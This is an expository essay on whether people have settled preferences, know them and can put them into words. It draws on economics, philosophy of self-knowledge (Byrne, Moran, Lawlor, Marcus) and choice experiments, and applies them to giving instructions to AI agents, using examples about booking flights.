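# Whether people can know and say what they want

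## The idea that a wish only needs clearer wording

People say what they want all the time, in restaurant orders, poll answers, votes, wills and, lately, instructions to computer programs. When the result disappoints them, they tend to blame the wording. Philosophers have long doubted that the wording is always at fault, and psychologists and economists have run experiments on the question for more than half a century. The doubts concern what a preference is, how well people know their own preferences, and how fully a sentence can express them.

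*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), which reports an experiment on how people can best instruct AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf), opens with a simple case. A traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and it buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller would have rejected this itinerary at a glance, but he didn't think to rule it out. Better wording, such as "the cheapest flight with no layover over six hours", would have completely solved his problem.

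A second traveller gives the same instruction but has never considered how much delay a saving is worth. She has no view on whether she would sit in an airport for fourteen hours to save $200. She may say yes if a friend asks her on a quiet morning, and no after a bad day at work. She could write a longer, more careful instruction with a number in it, but she would have made up the number in order to write it down.

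The idea that people already have their preferences and need only word them well can be called the expression view. It assumes that people have formed a preference before they are asked about it, that they know what it is, and that they can put it into words. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. A wine drinker can firmly prefer one bottle to another, and know it, but lack the vocabulary to describe the difference. A man can want to leave his job and realise it only after everyone else in the office has. The second traveller has the vocabulary she needs but no formed preference to describe, though it is easy to treat her like the first.

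*Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter on how researchers measure values, calls a view very like the expression view "an article of faith" among students of choice and attitudes. In this view, people have reasonably well-defined opinions, though perhaps not yet in words or numbers, and careful questioning brings them out without changing them. The chapter focuses on people who do not know what they want. A question can confuse them, hint at a correct answer, or suggest that their opinions are clearer than they are, and the researcher then records values that the questioning helped to produce.

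Builders of AI systems have adopted much of this belief. *AcCoRD* (2026) points out that most tests of AI agents start with an instruction that is supposed to contain the whole goal and every relevant preference, so the agent never needs to speak to the user again. Some newer tests withhold preferences, but according to *Beyond expert users* (2026), researchers have still modelled the user as an expert with a formed preference about every feature of a product. An agent does best with such a user by asking many questions at the start, because the simulated user can answer them all.

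Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, a review of experiments on choice, uses a joke about three baseball umpires, taken from Tversky and Thaler, to illustrate three views of how people know their values. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, values exist and people read them with some error, as they would read body temperature. The second calls pitches as they are, which corresponds to people knowing their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says pitches are nothing until he calls them, just as people might commonly construct their values while answering. The idea that a wish only needs clearer wording requires something close to the second view. The first view still assumes that preferences are already formed, but not that people reliably know them. Slovic sides with the third view, which drops both assumptions.

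### Desires, preferences and choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, finds the thought of it pleasant, keeps thinking about it, and judges that tea seems like a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies makes her state a desire. The most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. On rival theories, what makes the state a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, or the thing's appearing good.

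The action theory has trouble with a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then dispose him to serve that way. He surely doesn't want to double-fault. But the theory does fit the first traveller, who could be averse to long layovers without ever having thought about them. People can have a disposition without acting on it, like someone who craves mangoes but can't be bothered to go to the shop. The traveller's disposition was firm enough that he would have rejected the ticket on sight. In that sense, he already had the wish and just hadn't said it.

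The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". A person can want to save money and want to get home quickly without contradiction, while her preference is for one particular ticket over another. Many philosophers and some economists distinguish partial preferences, which rank options in one respect, from total preferences, which rank them all things considered. "Buy the cheapest flight" states a partial preference for lower fares as though it were a total one. The first traveller had a total preference behind that instruction, at least about long layovers. The second has a partial preference about price and another about time, but no total preference yet that combines them.

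Elicitation is any procedure for getting a preference out of a person, such as a question, a price or a choice. A stated preference is what people say they want, in an answer, a rating or an instruction. A revealed preference is what their choices imply. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Under the simplest such rule, if someone picks X when Y is also available, X is at least as good as Y for that person.

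But choices need interpreting too. The encyclopedia gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely goes without fruit rather than take the last apple in the basket. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Anyone who applied the rule mechanically would conclude from the first choice that going without is at least as good for her as having an apple, and from the second that having an apple is at least as good as going without. Together, these conclusions would make her indifferent, but she isn't. She likes apples and doesn't like taking the last one, which an observer who knows nothing about manners will miss.

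Economists disagree about what preferences are. Some hold that a preference is only a pattern in choices. If so, the second traveller acquires one by buying a ticket, and it makes little sense to ask whether she had it in mind beforehand. The expression view requires preferences to be states of mind, distinct from the choices they help to explain. Many economists accept that they are. In *Preferences and utility*, a chapter of their textbook, Osborne and Rubinstein take preferences to describe a person's "mental attitude, outside the context of any choice".

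### The economist's standard model

Economists define the notion precisely with two conditions. The notation A ≽ B means that a person considers A at least as good as B.

- **Completeness:** for every pair of options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. If both hold, the person is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Suppose flight A costs $900 and takes 40 hours, flight B costs $1,000 and takes 32, and flight C costs $1,100 and takes 24. A traveller thinks saving eight hours is well worth $100, so he prefers B to A and C to B. Transitivity then requires him to prefer C to A. But when he sees A and C side by side, the $200 gap shocks him and he prefers A, which makes his preferences circular.

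The money pump, an argument that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, shows what is wrong with circular preferences like the traveller's. He holds a ticket for A. A dealer offers to exchange it for B, for the difference in fare plus a $10 fee, and he accepts. He moves from B to C on the same terms. Then the dealer offers him A again, with the $200 difference refunded less another $10, and he accepts again. He now holds the ticket he started with and is $30 poorer, and nothing in his preferences prevents another round. The argument works only if there is always some sum he would pay for the next exchange, however many he has already made. A real traveller would presumably realize what the dealer was doing.

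If a ranking of a handful of flights is complete and transitive, numbers can represent it. A utility function u assigns each option a number so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. If someone ranks C above B and B above A, the function can assign 3 to C, 2 to B and 1 to A, or 1,000, 50 and 1, because only the order matters. The traveller with the circular preferences has no utility function, because no numbers can satisfy u(C) > u(B) > u(A) > u(C).

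Utility here does not mean an amount of pleasure, as it largely did for economists until Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure such amounts accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings. Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to infer some information about strength of preference from choices between gambles. They took a gamble's value to be its expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

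Completeness is the formal version of the assumption that people's preferences are already formed. If the second traveller's preferences are complete, she already ranks the fourteen-hour wait that saves $200 against the quick connection at full fare, though she has never thought about either. Some philosophers object that certain pairs of options stay unranked however long a person reflects.

One can use the model without believing that people carry such rankings in their heads. Limits of perception alone are a problem for that belief. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one more grain than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between one cup and the next, so a drinker is indifferent between them, yet she may clearly prefer the first cup to the thousandth. Her preferences violate transitivity, but it is hard to say she has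 made a mistake.

Expected-utility theory can still help predict choices in a group where most people violate it. Ellis and Huang fitted a simple expected-utility model to 13 choices between gambles by each of 267 people, then used it to predict each person's choices in 13 new problems. Three quarters of the participants had shown at least one of the violations of the theory that the first set of questions tested for, yet the model predicted 75% of the new choices correctly. Some of those choices were easy, and an AI model that knew nothing about the individual got 65% right, but the difference suggests that the fitted model captured something useful about each person.

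An economist who wants to know how a tax will affect sales can often use the model without explaining what causes people's choices. Psychologists also use it as a standard, because they can identify a departure from transitivity only after defining what transitivity requires. Neither use is evidence for the expression view, because people's choices can follow a formula whether they consult a stored ranking or work out an answer each time in roughly the same way.

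### Four ways a statement can fail

The request "Buy the cheapest flight" can go wrong in at least four ways with exactly the same wording. Asking "Would you wait fourteen hours to save $200?" helps to tell them apart.

The speaker may have left out something he knows. When asked about it, he says no at once and would say no again tomorrow, so asking him is enough to find out what he omitted.

He may also say yes, believe it, and find out by the tenth hour in the terminal that he was mistaken. In *What Do You Really Want?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Quassim Cassam describes a diner who orders a gin and tonic and realises, the moment it arrives, that it wasn't what he really wanted. Clearer wording wouldn't have helped, since the waiter brought exactly what the diner asked for. One could object that the diner did want the drink and then changed his mind. His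 behaviour alone can't show which happened, and the same difficulty arises whenever someone claims to have discovered a preference.

A divided speaker, by contrast, may strongly want both to protect his savings and to arrive rested for his sister's wedding. If he gives only one of these wishes as his answer, he leaves out the other. Even if he described his state of mind perfectly, the agent would still not know which ticket to buy.

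Finally, a person may have no definite wish to state, as with the second traveller. She will probably answer the question anyway, since people usually do. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, think everyone has this problem. They say nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people build specific preferences from more basic values and look for cues in a world that "might be indifferent, helpful, or manipulative". The second traveller cares about money and rest, and a saving shown in large red type on an airline's website is one such cue.

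Software designers face some of the same distinctions. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) separates tools that help users discover preferences they haven't fully formed, tools that help them fill in details that are still open, and tools that clarify intentions they have already settled on but communicated badly. These can look alike on the screen. Designing for users who are mistaken or divided is even harder, because a mistaken user may fill in a form just as a well-informed one would.

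The four failures also overlap in practice. Someone with no settled view may feel torn, and someone who says she wanted something all along may have decided a moment ago. Telling the failures apart takes several kinds of evidence. The philosophers' theories of how people find out what they want, which come next, bear on whether people know their preferences, as does the later material on self-deception and on forecasts of enjoyment. Experiments in which people explain their choices test whether people can say what they prefer, and whether saying it changes the preference. Research on answers constructed during questioning, the study of ambivalence and of options that resist ranking, and the dispute over whether a true preference lies beneath people's errors all address whether there was a formed preference to report. All three assumptions matter again when the listener is a machine that learns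 from people's comparisons, follows their instructions or helps them decide.

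## How people come to know their own desires

The expression view assumes that people know what they prefer. Philosophers have mostly studied the slightly simpler question of how someone knows that she wants a thing at all, before she compares it with anything else. Some think she finds out by asking what is good about the thing. Others think she knows by making up her mind, or, if she is rational, just by having the desire, or by working it out from evidence.

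### Being reliable about oneself, and having one's own method

In 1949 Gilbert Ryle attacked the Cartesian idea that each person has "privileged access" to his own mind. On that view, people are constantly aware of everything in their minds, can also inspect some of it by a kind of inner perception, and cannot be mistaken in either case. In *Knowing What I Want*, the philosopher Alex Byrne thinks this view is much too strong, but he keeps two weaker claims. The first is that people have privileged access in the sense that their beliefs about their own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other people's. The second is that they have peculiar access, which means they can learn about their own minds by a method that doesn't work on anyone else's.

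In one example, Jim sits in his office cubicle and believes that he wants a cup of tea and that his colleague Pam wants a coffee. He believes this about Pam because she normally has coffee at this hour and is heading for the kitchen. He is wrong, because she drank her coffee earlier and now wants a chocolate biscuit. Jim needs no such evidence to know that he wants tea, so his access to his own desire is "peculiar", unlike his access to Pam's. It is also "privileged", and people are right to trust him about it, because when a cup of tea is available he drinks it and is visibly satisfied.

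People have a way of knowing their own mental states that nobody else has (peculiar access), but this doesn't guarantee that they know them better than others do (privileged access). An anxious man can notice his anxiety in a way his wife can't, yet she may be the better judge of it. How reliably people know their own desires depends on the desire. Hardly anyone would dispute Jim's claim to want tea, but Byrne thinks it would be quite normal to question whether Jim really wants to run the company, or to stay single forever. People who protest that nobody else can tell them what they want may still be wrong about it.

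John Locke compared the way people know their own minds to perception, and some later philosophers supposed that the mind contains an internal scanner for its own states. Byrne prefers an explanation that doesn't require a special organ. He also thinks that people know all their mental states by basically one capacity. If they detected itches by one faculty and beliefs by another, someone could presumably lose the first and keep the second, and would then have to infer that his shin itched from noticing that he was scratching it. No such people seem to exist. Byrne therefore expects that an explanation of how people know their beliefs would work in roughly the same form for desires.

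### Looking at the thing wanted

His explanation for belief comes from Gareth Evans, who pointed out in 1982 that someone who wonders whether she believes there will be a third world war thinks about the state of the world, exactly as she would if she wondered whether there will be one. On this view, called the transparency account, people learn their own attitudes by looking at the world rather than into their minds.

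Byrne turns it into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p, where p is any statement. A similar rule would not tell Jim what Pam believes. He can't conclude that she believes he has a quarter in his pocket just because he has one. But he can hardly go wrong when he applies the rule to himself, because anyone who reasons from a statement already believes it, even if the statement is false.

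Several philosophers have objected that people can't find out what they want in a similar way, by answering a question about the world. Jim can tell whether he believes it is raining by thinking about the weather, but no fact about tea seems to settle whether he wants some. Byrne replies with an example in which a friend asks whether he wants to go to a sushi bar across town or an Indian restaurant across the street. He thinks about the food, the décor and the bother of crossing town, and hardly at all about his own mind, and answers that he wants the Indian. The example suggests a first rule: "If φing is the best option, believe that you want to φ", where φ stands for any action.

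The rule leaves out desires that people plainly know they have. Suppose Byrne would also be delighted to eat at the sushi bar. He knows that he wants to, and would happily go if the Indian restaurant were shut, but sushi isn't the best option, so he can't learn of this desire by following the rule. Following the rule would also lead people to believe they have desires they know they lack. Now suppose Byrne dislikes both cuisines and his companion, who would be so offended by a cancellation that he would refuse to publish Byrne's poetry. Going to the Indian restaurant is then the best option. Byrne goes, but knows perfectly well that he doesn't want to be there. Many philosophers would insist that he must have wanted to go in some sense, since he went on purpose. An ordinary diner would deny it, and Byrne wants to explain that denial.

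He therefore replaces one word: "If φing is a desirable option, believe that you want to φ." He calls an option desirable if it has qualities that cause people to want it, such as being pleasant or excellent. The sushi is desirable though it comes second, while the evening of curry and golf is only the best of several bad options and isn't desirable. People who are deciding whether to do something seldom count their own wanting as a point in its favour. When Byrne considers joining an argument in his department's lounge, he wonders whether the others would applaud his remarks or whether he would embarrass himself, not whether he wants to join in. This suggests that "desirable" doesn't just mean "desired", which would reduce the rule to believing that you want whatever you want.

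The rule still has limits, as Byrne's own example shows. A man lies on his sofa, wallowing in misery. The sun is out, and he knows that a bike ride by the river would cheer him up. Cycling is a desirable option, but he doesn't want to go. He has no stronger desire to stay, either, since he doesn't care either way. If he followed the rule mechanically, he would falsely believe that he wants to go cycling.

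Byrne makes two replies. The first is that people usually want what they think desirable, so the rule is reliable enough to give knowledge, much as dark clouds are a good enough sign of rain. The second is that the man on the sofa won't follow the rule, because he believes that he intends to stay put, that staying rules out cycling, and that staying is neither desirable nor better overall. Since the bicycle is right there, he can ask himself why he isn't riding it. This seems true to life, but it means he is drawing a conclusion from his own inertia as well as thinking about the river and the weather. Byrne accepts that a full account of how people know their desires depends partly on how they know their intentions.

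Lauren Ashwell's *Knowing Our Desires* raises a broader objection to an earlier version of this theory. People can judge something valuable without wanting it, and want something without judging it valuable. Ashwell can judge that exercise is valuable, because her doctor and the *New York Times* tell her so, and know that she doesn't want to do any. She can also know that she wants another drink while thinking it a bad idea. Byrne had suggested that "valuable" need only mean that there is something to be said for the drink, but the same is true of nearly everything. Burning the family photographs would keep her warm on a cold night, and she has no desire to burn them. Byrne's later rule, which requires an option to be desirable outright and not just in some respect, answers the photograph example but doesn't obviously answer the other two.

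Ashwell also rejects a revised view, on which people learn what they want from how desirable a thing looks to them, whatever they judge about it. On this view, chocolate cake looks tasty in much the same way as it looks brown, whereas flossing may have no visible appeal even to someone who believes her dentist. Ashwell objects that people can like something without feeling motivated to get it, and how good it looks seems to go with the liking. She also cites research on children. If desirability seemed to be a plain property of the cake, like its colour, small children should assume that everyone wants cake. Yet by about two and a half they recognise that people want different things, earlier than they recognise that people believe different things. This evidence is only suggestive, since a child could notice that her brother refuses cake and still learn whether she wants it by looking at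 the cake. Ashwell concludes that people do have to attend to the thing they may want, but that they must also "keep one eye on ourselves".

Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, defends Byrne against a harder case from Ashwell, in which the man on the couch also judges lying there desirable, because it is comfortable and takes no effort. Byrne's explanation assumed that staying had nothing to recommend it, so it doesn't apply here. Roche answers that Byrne's rule should use only judgments that take everything into account, and that a man in such a mood may well judge cycling undesirable overall. If he doesn't, Roche argues, he can still tell from his behaviour and feelings that he doesn't want to go.

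Roche treats a smoker called Sinclair in the same way. Sinclair has decided that he urgently needs to quit, yet he keeps checking his watch before his break and glancing at the purse where a colleague keeps her cigarettes. Perhaps he has a strong urge for nicotine but no real desire, or perhaps he does want a cigarette and infers this from his anxiety and from the images of cigarettes that fill his mind. Roche may be right that people overrate such conflicts because agreement is too dull to notice, as when a father wants his children to be healthy and thinks their health desirable. But on this defence, people often rely on evidence about themselves when their judgments and desires conflict, which is when they are most likely to wonder what they want.

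Byrne also says in a note that he leaves preference aside. A traveller could use his rule to learn that she wants both a low fare and a short wait, and still not know which ticket she prefers.

### Making up one's mind

The diner in Byrne's example had no desire to go to the Indian restaurant until his friend asked. He then weighed the options, formed the desire, and knew he had it. Richard Moran, in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, asks why there should be any differences between how people know their own minds and how they know other people's. As Lawlor (2009) describes it in *Knowing What One Wants*, his answer is that people have a say in what their own attitudes are. On this view, when a rational person asks whether she wants something, she considers whether it is worth wanting. She weighs the reasons, and in reaching a verdict she forms the desire, or forms it afresh. She may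 have first acquired it without deliberation, but to know it in the ordinary first-person way she has to be able to endorse it now.

Moran allows that a person could learn that she wants revenge by taking her therapist's word for it. But if she sees no reason for revenge, she is estranged from the desire, and Moran denies that knowing about it in this way is ordinary self-knowledge. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, he reports that critics have asked what is supposed to be wrong with a spectator's view of oneself, and whether it really amounts to dodging responsibility.

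The desire to change jobs fits Moran's account well. A woman's desire to leave depends on what she believes about her present job and her prospects elsewhere, and one expects it to go away if she learns that those beliefs were false. Moran sets aside hunger and exhaustion as "brute" desires that simply come over people. But Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, points out that plenty of desires with no basis in bodily need also persist when a person judges against them. Someone can decide that it would be good to cycle to work and still want to drive, or that it would be a mistake to speak their mind to the boss and still want to do it. Moran has conceded that he might want something precisely because it is trivial and disgusting, and still acknowledge the desire as his own. He says that the account of belief needs "substantial modifications" to cover such a case, but he doesn't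 spell them out.

Perhaps "worth wanting" should mean attractive to the person, whether or not the thing is good. Webber thinks only this reading fits people as they are, and that it makes Moran's account depend on people knowing some of their desires before they deliberate. To work out how attractive a new job is, a woman needs to know how much she wants shorter hours or friendlier colleagues. Her past behaviour would be a poor guide to these desires. In Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*, Daniel sets out to drown his cats to prove that he isn't sentimental, but when he gets to the river he can't do it. He had considered the evidence about himself and misread it.

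Webber's alternative also comes from Sartre. Desires affect how things strike people, so that a glass of water looks inviting to someone thirsty. A woman unsure about her job can think about the commute and notice whether it seems arduous, then do the same with a day among her colleagues. This is close to the repair that Ashwell tried and gave up. Webber says attention stays on the world throughout, and Ashwell says it has to turn partly inwards, but the difference may not matter much. Either way, the woman has to notice how the facts about the commute affect her, because the facts alone don't show what she wants.

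Lawlor's simpler complaint is that Moran has swapped one question for another. A woman can ask whether she keeps thinking about something because she wants it or because other people expect her to. She can conclude that she wants it but that it would be the wrong thing to pursue. Quassim Cassam, in The Philosophers' Magazine, makes much the same point about a drinker whose doctor has told him to cut down. The drinker has a good reason not to want a gin and tonic, but he wants one anyway. Cassam calls a creature whose desires always follow its reasons *homo philosophicus*, and he considers it as mythical as the perfectly rational consumer of economics.

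### Knowing a desire by having it, and changing it by naming it

A woman with flu who wants to feel better knows that she wants this, apparently without weighing reasons or studying herself. Sydney Shoemaker, whose view Lawlor also sets out, holds something like this about desires in general. He takes them to be self-intimating, meaning that a rational person who has a desire thereby knows that she has it, provided she has the concept of desire. In his test, a rational person who wants tea will, other things being equal, say yes to "Shall I give you some tea?" If she also understands what wanting is, she will say yes to "Do you want some tea?" She needs no evidence for either answer.

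Byrne finds self-intimation extremely implausible. For example, Pam can't recall her new officemate's name, so she can't say that she believes it is Andy. But she must have believed it all along, because the name comes back to her on the train home. This case concerns a belief, but nothing obvious prevents people from being unable to recall a desire in the same way.

Lawlor applies Shoemaker's question to a mother who is unsure about having a second baby: "Shall I give you another child?" The mother is unlikely to know the answer right away, and would have to think about it and see how she reacts. Shoemaker could say that she doesn't have the desire yet and will know about it when she does. Lawlor replies that this misdescribes the search, because people in the mother's position often feel that there is something to discover. That feeling is common, but it is weak evidence that there is,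 since people can also feel sure that a question has a right answer when they are about to settle it by choosing.

Again in Lawlor's account, Charles Taylor's view implies that the search may alter what the mother is looking for. Taylor argues that the interpretation someone accepts of her own emotion helps determine what that emotion is, and he ties desires closely to emotions. A man who feels ashamed, for example, wants to hide. He might also say that he wants his pride back, but nobody could understand him without some grasp of shame, dignity and respect. On Taylor's view, a new description has to come to feel right to the person, so people can't change a feeling at will by renaming it.

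If he is correct, the third assumption of the expression view fails, because putting a desire into words helps to form it. A woman who has felt uneasy about a friendship for months may, after saying that she is jealous, want different things, such as an apology or some distance. The claim is much less convincing for thirst, which a dog can have without any words. Psychologists have run experiments to find out how much ordinary preferences change when people explain them.

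### Katherine and the second child

In Lawlor's paper, a young mother called Katherine is standing by her son's crib, watching him sleep, when she hears the words "have another" in her head. They startle her. She can't tell whether they are an instruction, an answer or a question, though she realises she has been thinking on and off about having another child.

After that, Katherine notices herself lingering over the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms as she puts away clothes her son has outgrown. When an acquaintance reveals that she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. But she has felt wistful about her son's growing up for months, so none of this settles whether she wants another child. She tells herself "I think I want another" and waits to see whether she resists. If she does, she goes back over what she has been imagining, on purpose this time, and she may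 notice that every baby she imagines is just like her son was. In that case, what she really wants is to have him all over again. Or she may imagine a newborn's cries and the night feeds, and find that she enjoys dwelling on those too.

Lawlor calls this causal self-interpretation. Katherine asks what makes her keep coming back to these scenes, and infers a desire as the best explanation. She doesn't ask what it would be reasonable for someone in her situation to imagine. Lawlor guesses that desires cause such scenes because attention is limited, and people are more likely to act on a desire if it produces images that hold their attention. In this account, no part of Katherine's mind sends her messages, which avoids a puzzle like that of how people could deceive themselves on purpose.

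A person's description of what she wants seems to have stuck when the desire explains what she has been imagining and accepting it changes what she imagines next. She begins to feel hope or anticipation, and her question changes from "do I want this?" to "how might we?" Lawlor doesn't treat these signs as proof, because some people find not knowing so uncomfortable that they cling to the first answer they try and then manage to live with it.

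The change in what Katherine imagines also can't show that she discovered a desire rather than created one, because she would feel hopeful and start to plan even if she had simply decided to have another child. Her earlier imaginings are better evidence because they came before she had given any answer, and a rival explanation, such as wanting her son's babyhood back, has to fit the same scenes. Even so, a neat explanation can be false, and psychologists have found that people give confident but mistaken reasons for their own choices.

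Cassam takes Katherine's case as a model for much smaller ones. He distinguishes substantial self-knowledge, such as knowledge of one's character, values and fundamental desires, from mundane self-knowledge, such as knowing that one wants a gin and tonic. He thinks the difference is one of degree. On his account, a diner ordering a drink may picture a gin and tonic or remember how much he enjoyed one the night before. He then infers that he wants one from the effect of these thoughts, too quickly to notice the inference. This would explain how he can be wrong, since people can misread evidence, and how strong feelings can correct people. Proust's Marcel assumes that he no longer loves Albertine, and learns otherwise from his anguish when he hears that she has left.

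An inference too quick to notice looks the same as no inference. Lawlor is more cautious about simple cases, and grants that having a desire as simple as thirst is very plausibly enough for knowing it. Her claim concerns wants that people can be unsure about, including fairly small ones, such as wanting to go for a run or buy a pair of shoes.

### What a diner learns from a menu

Eric Marcus's essay *Knowing What You Want* opens with a starving diner who thinks everything on the menu looks amazing and looks at it more closely to find out what he wants. It is odd that this works, because the menu describes the food, not what the diner wants. Marcus considers only desires for things that people expect to enjoy, but these include careers, homes and marriages as well as meals.

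Marcus tells three stories about a woman called Issa. In the first, she is hungry and asks her roommate Rudy what she wants to eat. He says ice cream, because she is always happy when she has it and regrets eating anything else. She has good reason to believe him, so she goes to the freezer. In the second, she feels listless and tries ice cream because it has helped with such moods before. In the third, she wakes in the middle of the night craving a bowl of ice cream and goes to the kitchen. Marcus argues that only the third Issa acts on a desire for ice cream in the ordinary sense. The first acts on Rudy's advice, and the second on a hypothesis about her moods.

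Marcus thinks the stories count against both Byrne and Lawlor, because both say that people infer what they want. An inference could leave Issa with a true and well-supported belief that she wants ice cream, while the thought of it moves her no more than it did when Rudy suggested it. Marcus still sees a use for Katherine's search, because it can lead her to feel the desire from the inside, and then she no longer needs the search.

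His own account draws on Aristotle. Wanting ice cream, in this sense, means taking pleasure in imagining eating it. That pleasure is a shadow of the one that eating it would give. People who feel it don't have to infer what they want, just as they don't have to infer what they are enjoying while they eat. A menu helps because it gives the diner dishes to imagine.

Anticipation can mislead, however. A man who has an affair with a film star and finds it miserable can say that he thought he wanted the affair but really didn't, or that he wanted it and it was a mistake. Marcus considers the first description more basic. On his view, people know what they want when the thing they pursue gives them the pleasure they anticipated, so it is quite normal not to know what one wants. If someone deliberately passed the salt and sincerely denied doing so, we would suspect that something was badly wrong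 with him. The man who had the affair simply misjudged how he would respond, perhaps because he had never tried anything like it.

Marcus treats a wrong prediction of enjoyment as ignorance of a desire, but the two seem worth keeping apart. One can reject this part and still accept the account of craving. On the theory that desire is a disposition to act, the man did want the affair, since he did what he believed would bring it about. Most of his friends would probably agree that he wanted it.

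### Failing to find out and failing to decide

What people mean when they say "I don't know what I want" depends on which of these accounts applies to them.

| Account | Why she doesn't know what she wants | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Byrne | She hasn't judged whether the option is desirable, or her desire doesn't match her judgment | Choosing a restaurant |
| Moran | She hasn't made up her mind | Changing jobs |
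| Shoemaker | She has no such desire yet, or isn't fully rational | Thirst |
| Taylor | She hasn't found the words that would help to give the feeling its shape | Shame and jealousy |
| Lawlor and Cassam | She has a desire and hasn't identified it | Having another child |
| Marcus | She can't imagine what she would enjoy, or imagines it wrongly | Meals and careers |

Shoemaker's account suits thirst best, and Marcus's does nearly as well, because a thirsty person feels the appeal of a drink without having to work anything out. Moran leaves such wants aside, since it would be strange to deliberate about whether to want water. Life choices usually call for both Lawlor's account and Moran's. Katherine may find out that she wants another child and still have to decide whether to have one, which raises questions about money, health and the rest of the family that she can't answer by daydreaming.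 Lawlor thinks that knowing what one wants is sometimes a necessary first step towards such a decision. She also notes that people often don't ask what they want until an opportunity comes up, such as an invitation to visit a city, so facing a decision can prompt them to find out what they want.

How best to help Katherine depends on whether she has failed to identify a desire or hasn't yet formed one. If she has a desire she hasn't identified, time, memories and a friend's questions can all supply evidence, and her first answer may well be wrong. If she hasn't formed one, the questions can't uncover it, and whoever asks them will partly influence her eventual answer. The traveller who has never weighed a fourteen-hour wait against $200 is closer to this second case. She has no months of daydreams to interpret. She can imagine the wait and notice how she feels about it, but then she has to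 decide.

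## What people say about their choices, and what saying it changes

After the traveller picks a ticket, a friend may ask her why, and she will probably have an answer. She might say, and believe, that fourteen hours in an airport would ruin her first day in Washington, when she was really put off by a photograph of a crowded departure lounge next to the cheaper fare. She would then be wrong about why she wants the quick connection, but right that she wants it.

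Most experiments on how people explain their choices test whether they know why they want something. People can be badly mistaken about that and still know what they want, just as a man can know he has a headache without knowing what caused it. But knowing why and knowing what are connected, because having to give reasons sometimes changes what people want.

### Four pairs of stockings

The classic case against trusting people's explanations of their choices comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In what was presented as a consumer survey, they asked passers-by to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. They gave all sorts of reasons for their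 choices, but according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied it had any effect when asked directly.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this situation explain their choice by asking what would plausibly make someone prefer a pair of stockings, not by remembering how they decided. A finer knit is a much more plausible reason than the pair being on the right. On this view, people explain their choices correctly when the real influence is easy to notice and is the kind of thing they expect to matter, but even then only because their general theory of what affects choices happens to fit the case.

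The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They also reanalysed one of Nisbett's own experiments and found clear evidence that people had some access to what had influenced them. They thought researchers should ask when people have such access, not whether they have it.

*Telling Just What We Know*, a philosophy article from December 2025, objects on different grounds that the position of the stockings was a cause of the shopper's decision but not part of her deciding, and that introspection can only reveal the deciding. Suppose a shopper handles the pairs from left to right, and the last one feels slightly smoother to her. If she says she chose it because it felt smoothest, she has described her thinking accurately, even though she doesn't know that the order affected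 how it felt. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it won't help a shopper decide whether to trust her preference for the last pair.

The choice was also unusual because the stockings were identical. No reason that mentioned their quality could have been correct, yet the interviewer asked people to pick the best and explain why. The result shows how readily people find a difference where none exists. It is much weaker evidence about how well they explain choices between things that do differ.

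A few of the older experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed concern what people feel as well as why they feel it. In one, people with a fear of snakes watched slides of snakes while listening to a steady heartbeat that they believed was their own. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but thought they were just noise. But when the researchers asked how frightened of snakes they were, their answers showed no drop in fear. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people can fail to report even the new feeling. The participants may also have been just as scared as before, but more confident that they could cope.

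### Choosing between homes and films

People choosing a home have far more information to use than the shoppers did, and Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that they can often describe rather well what they base their choices on. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described in a table by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers had asked participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but hadn't warned them that they would have to report on it. Afterwards, participants rated how much each feature had mattered to them and said what method they had used.

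To check these reports, Morris and colleagues fitted mathematical models to each person's choices. In the fullest model, the value V of a home is a weighted sum of its features:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here each x is the home's score on a feature, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the person gives that feature. Suppose someone cares only about size, with a weight of 0.75, and the kitchen, with a weight of 0.20. A very large home with a poor kitchen, scoring 1 and 0.2, is worth 0.79 to her. A smaller home with an excellent kitchen, scoring 0.5 and 1, is worth 0.575, so she chooses the large one.

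People often simplify this calculation. They may go by a single feature, give equal weight to every feature they care about, or note only which home is better on each feature, not by how much. Someone who gives size and kitchen a weight of 1 each gets totals of 1.2 and 1.5 for the same two homes and chooses the smaller home. Only 40% of participants used the full calculation. Morris and colleagues point out that studies from the 1970s and 1980s assumed everyone did, and so probably misjudged how much people knew.

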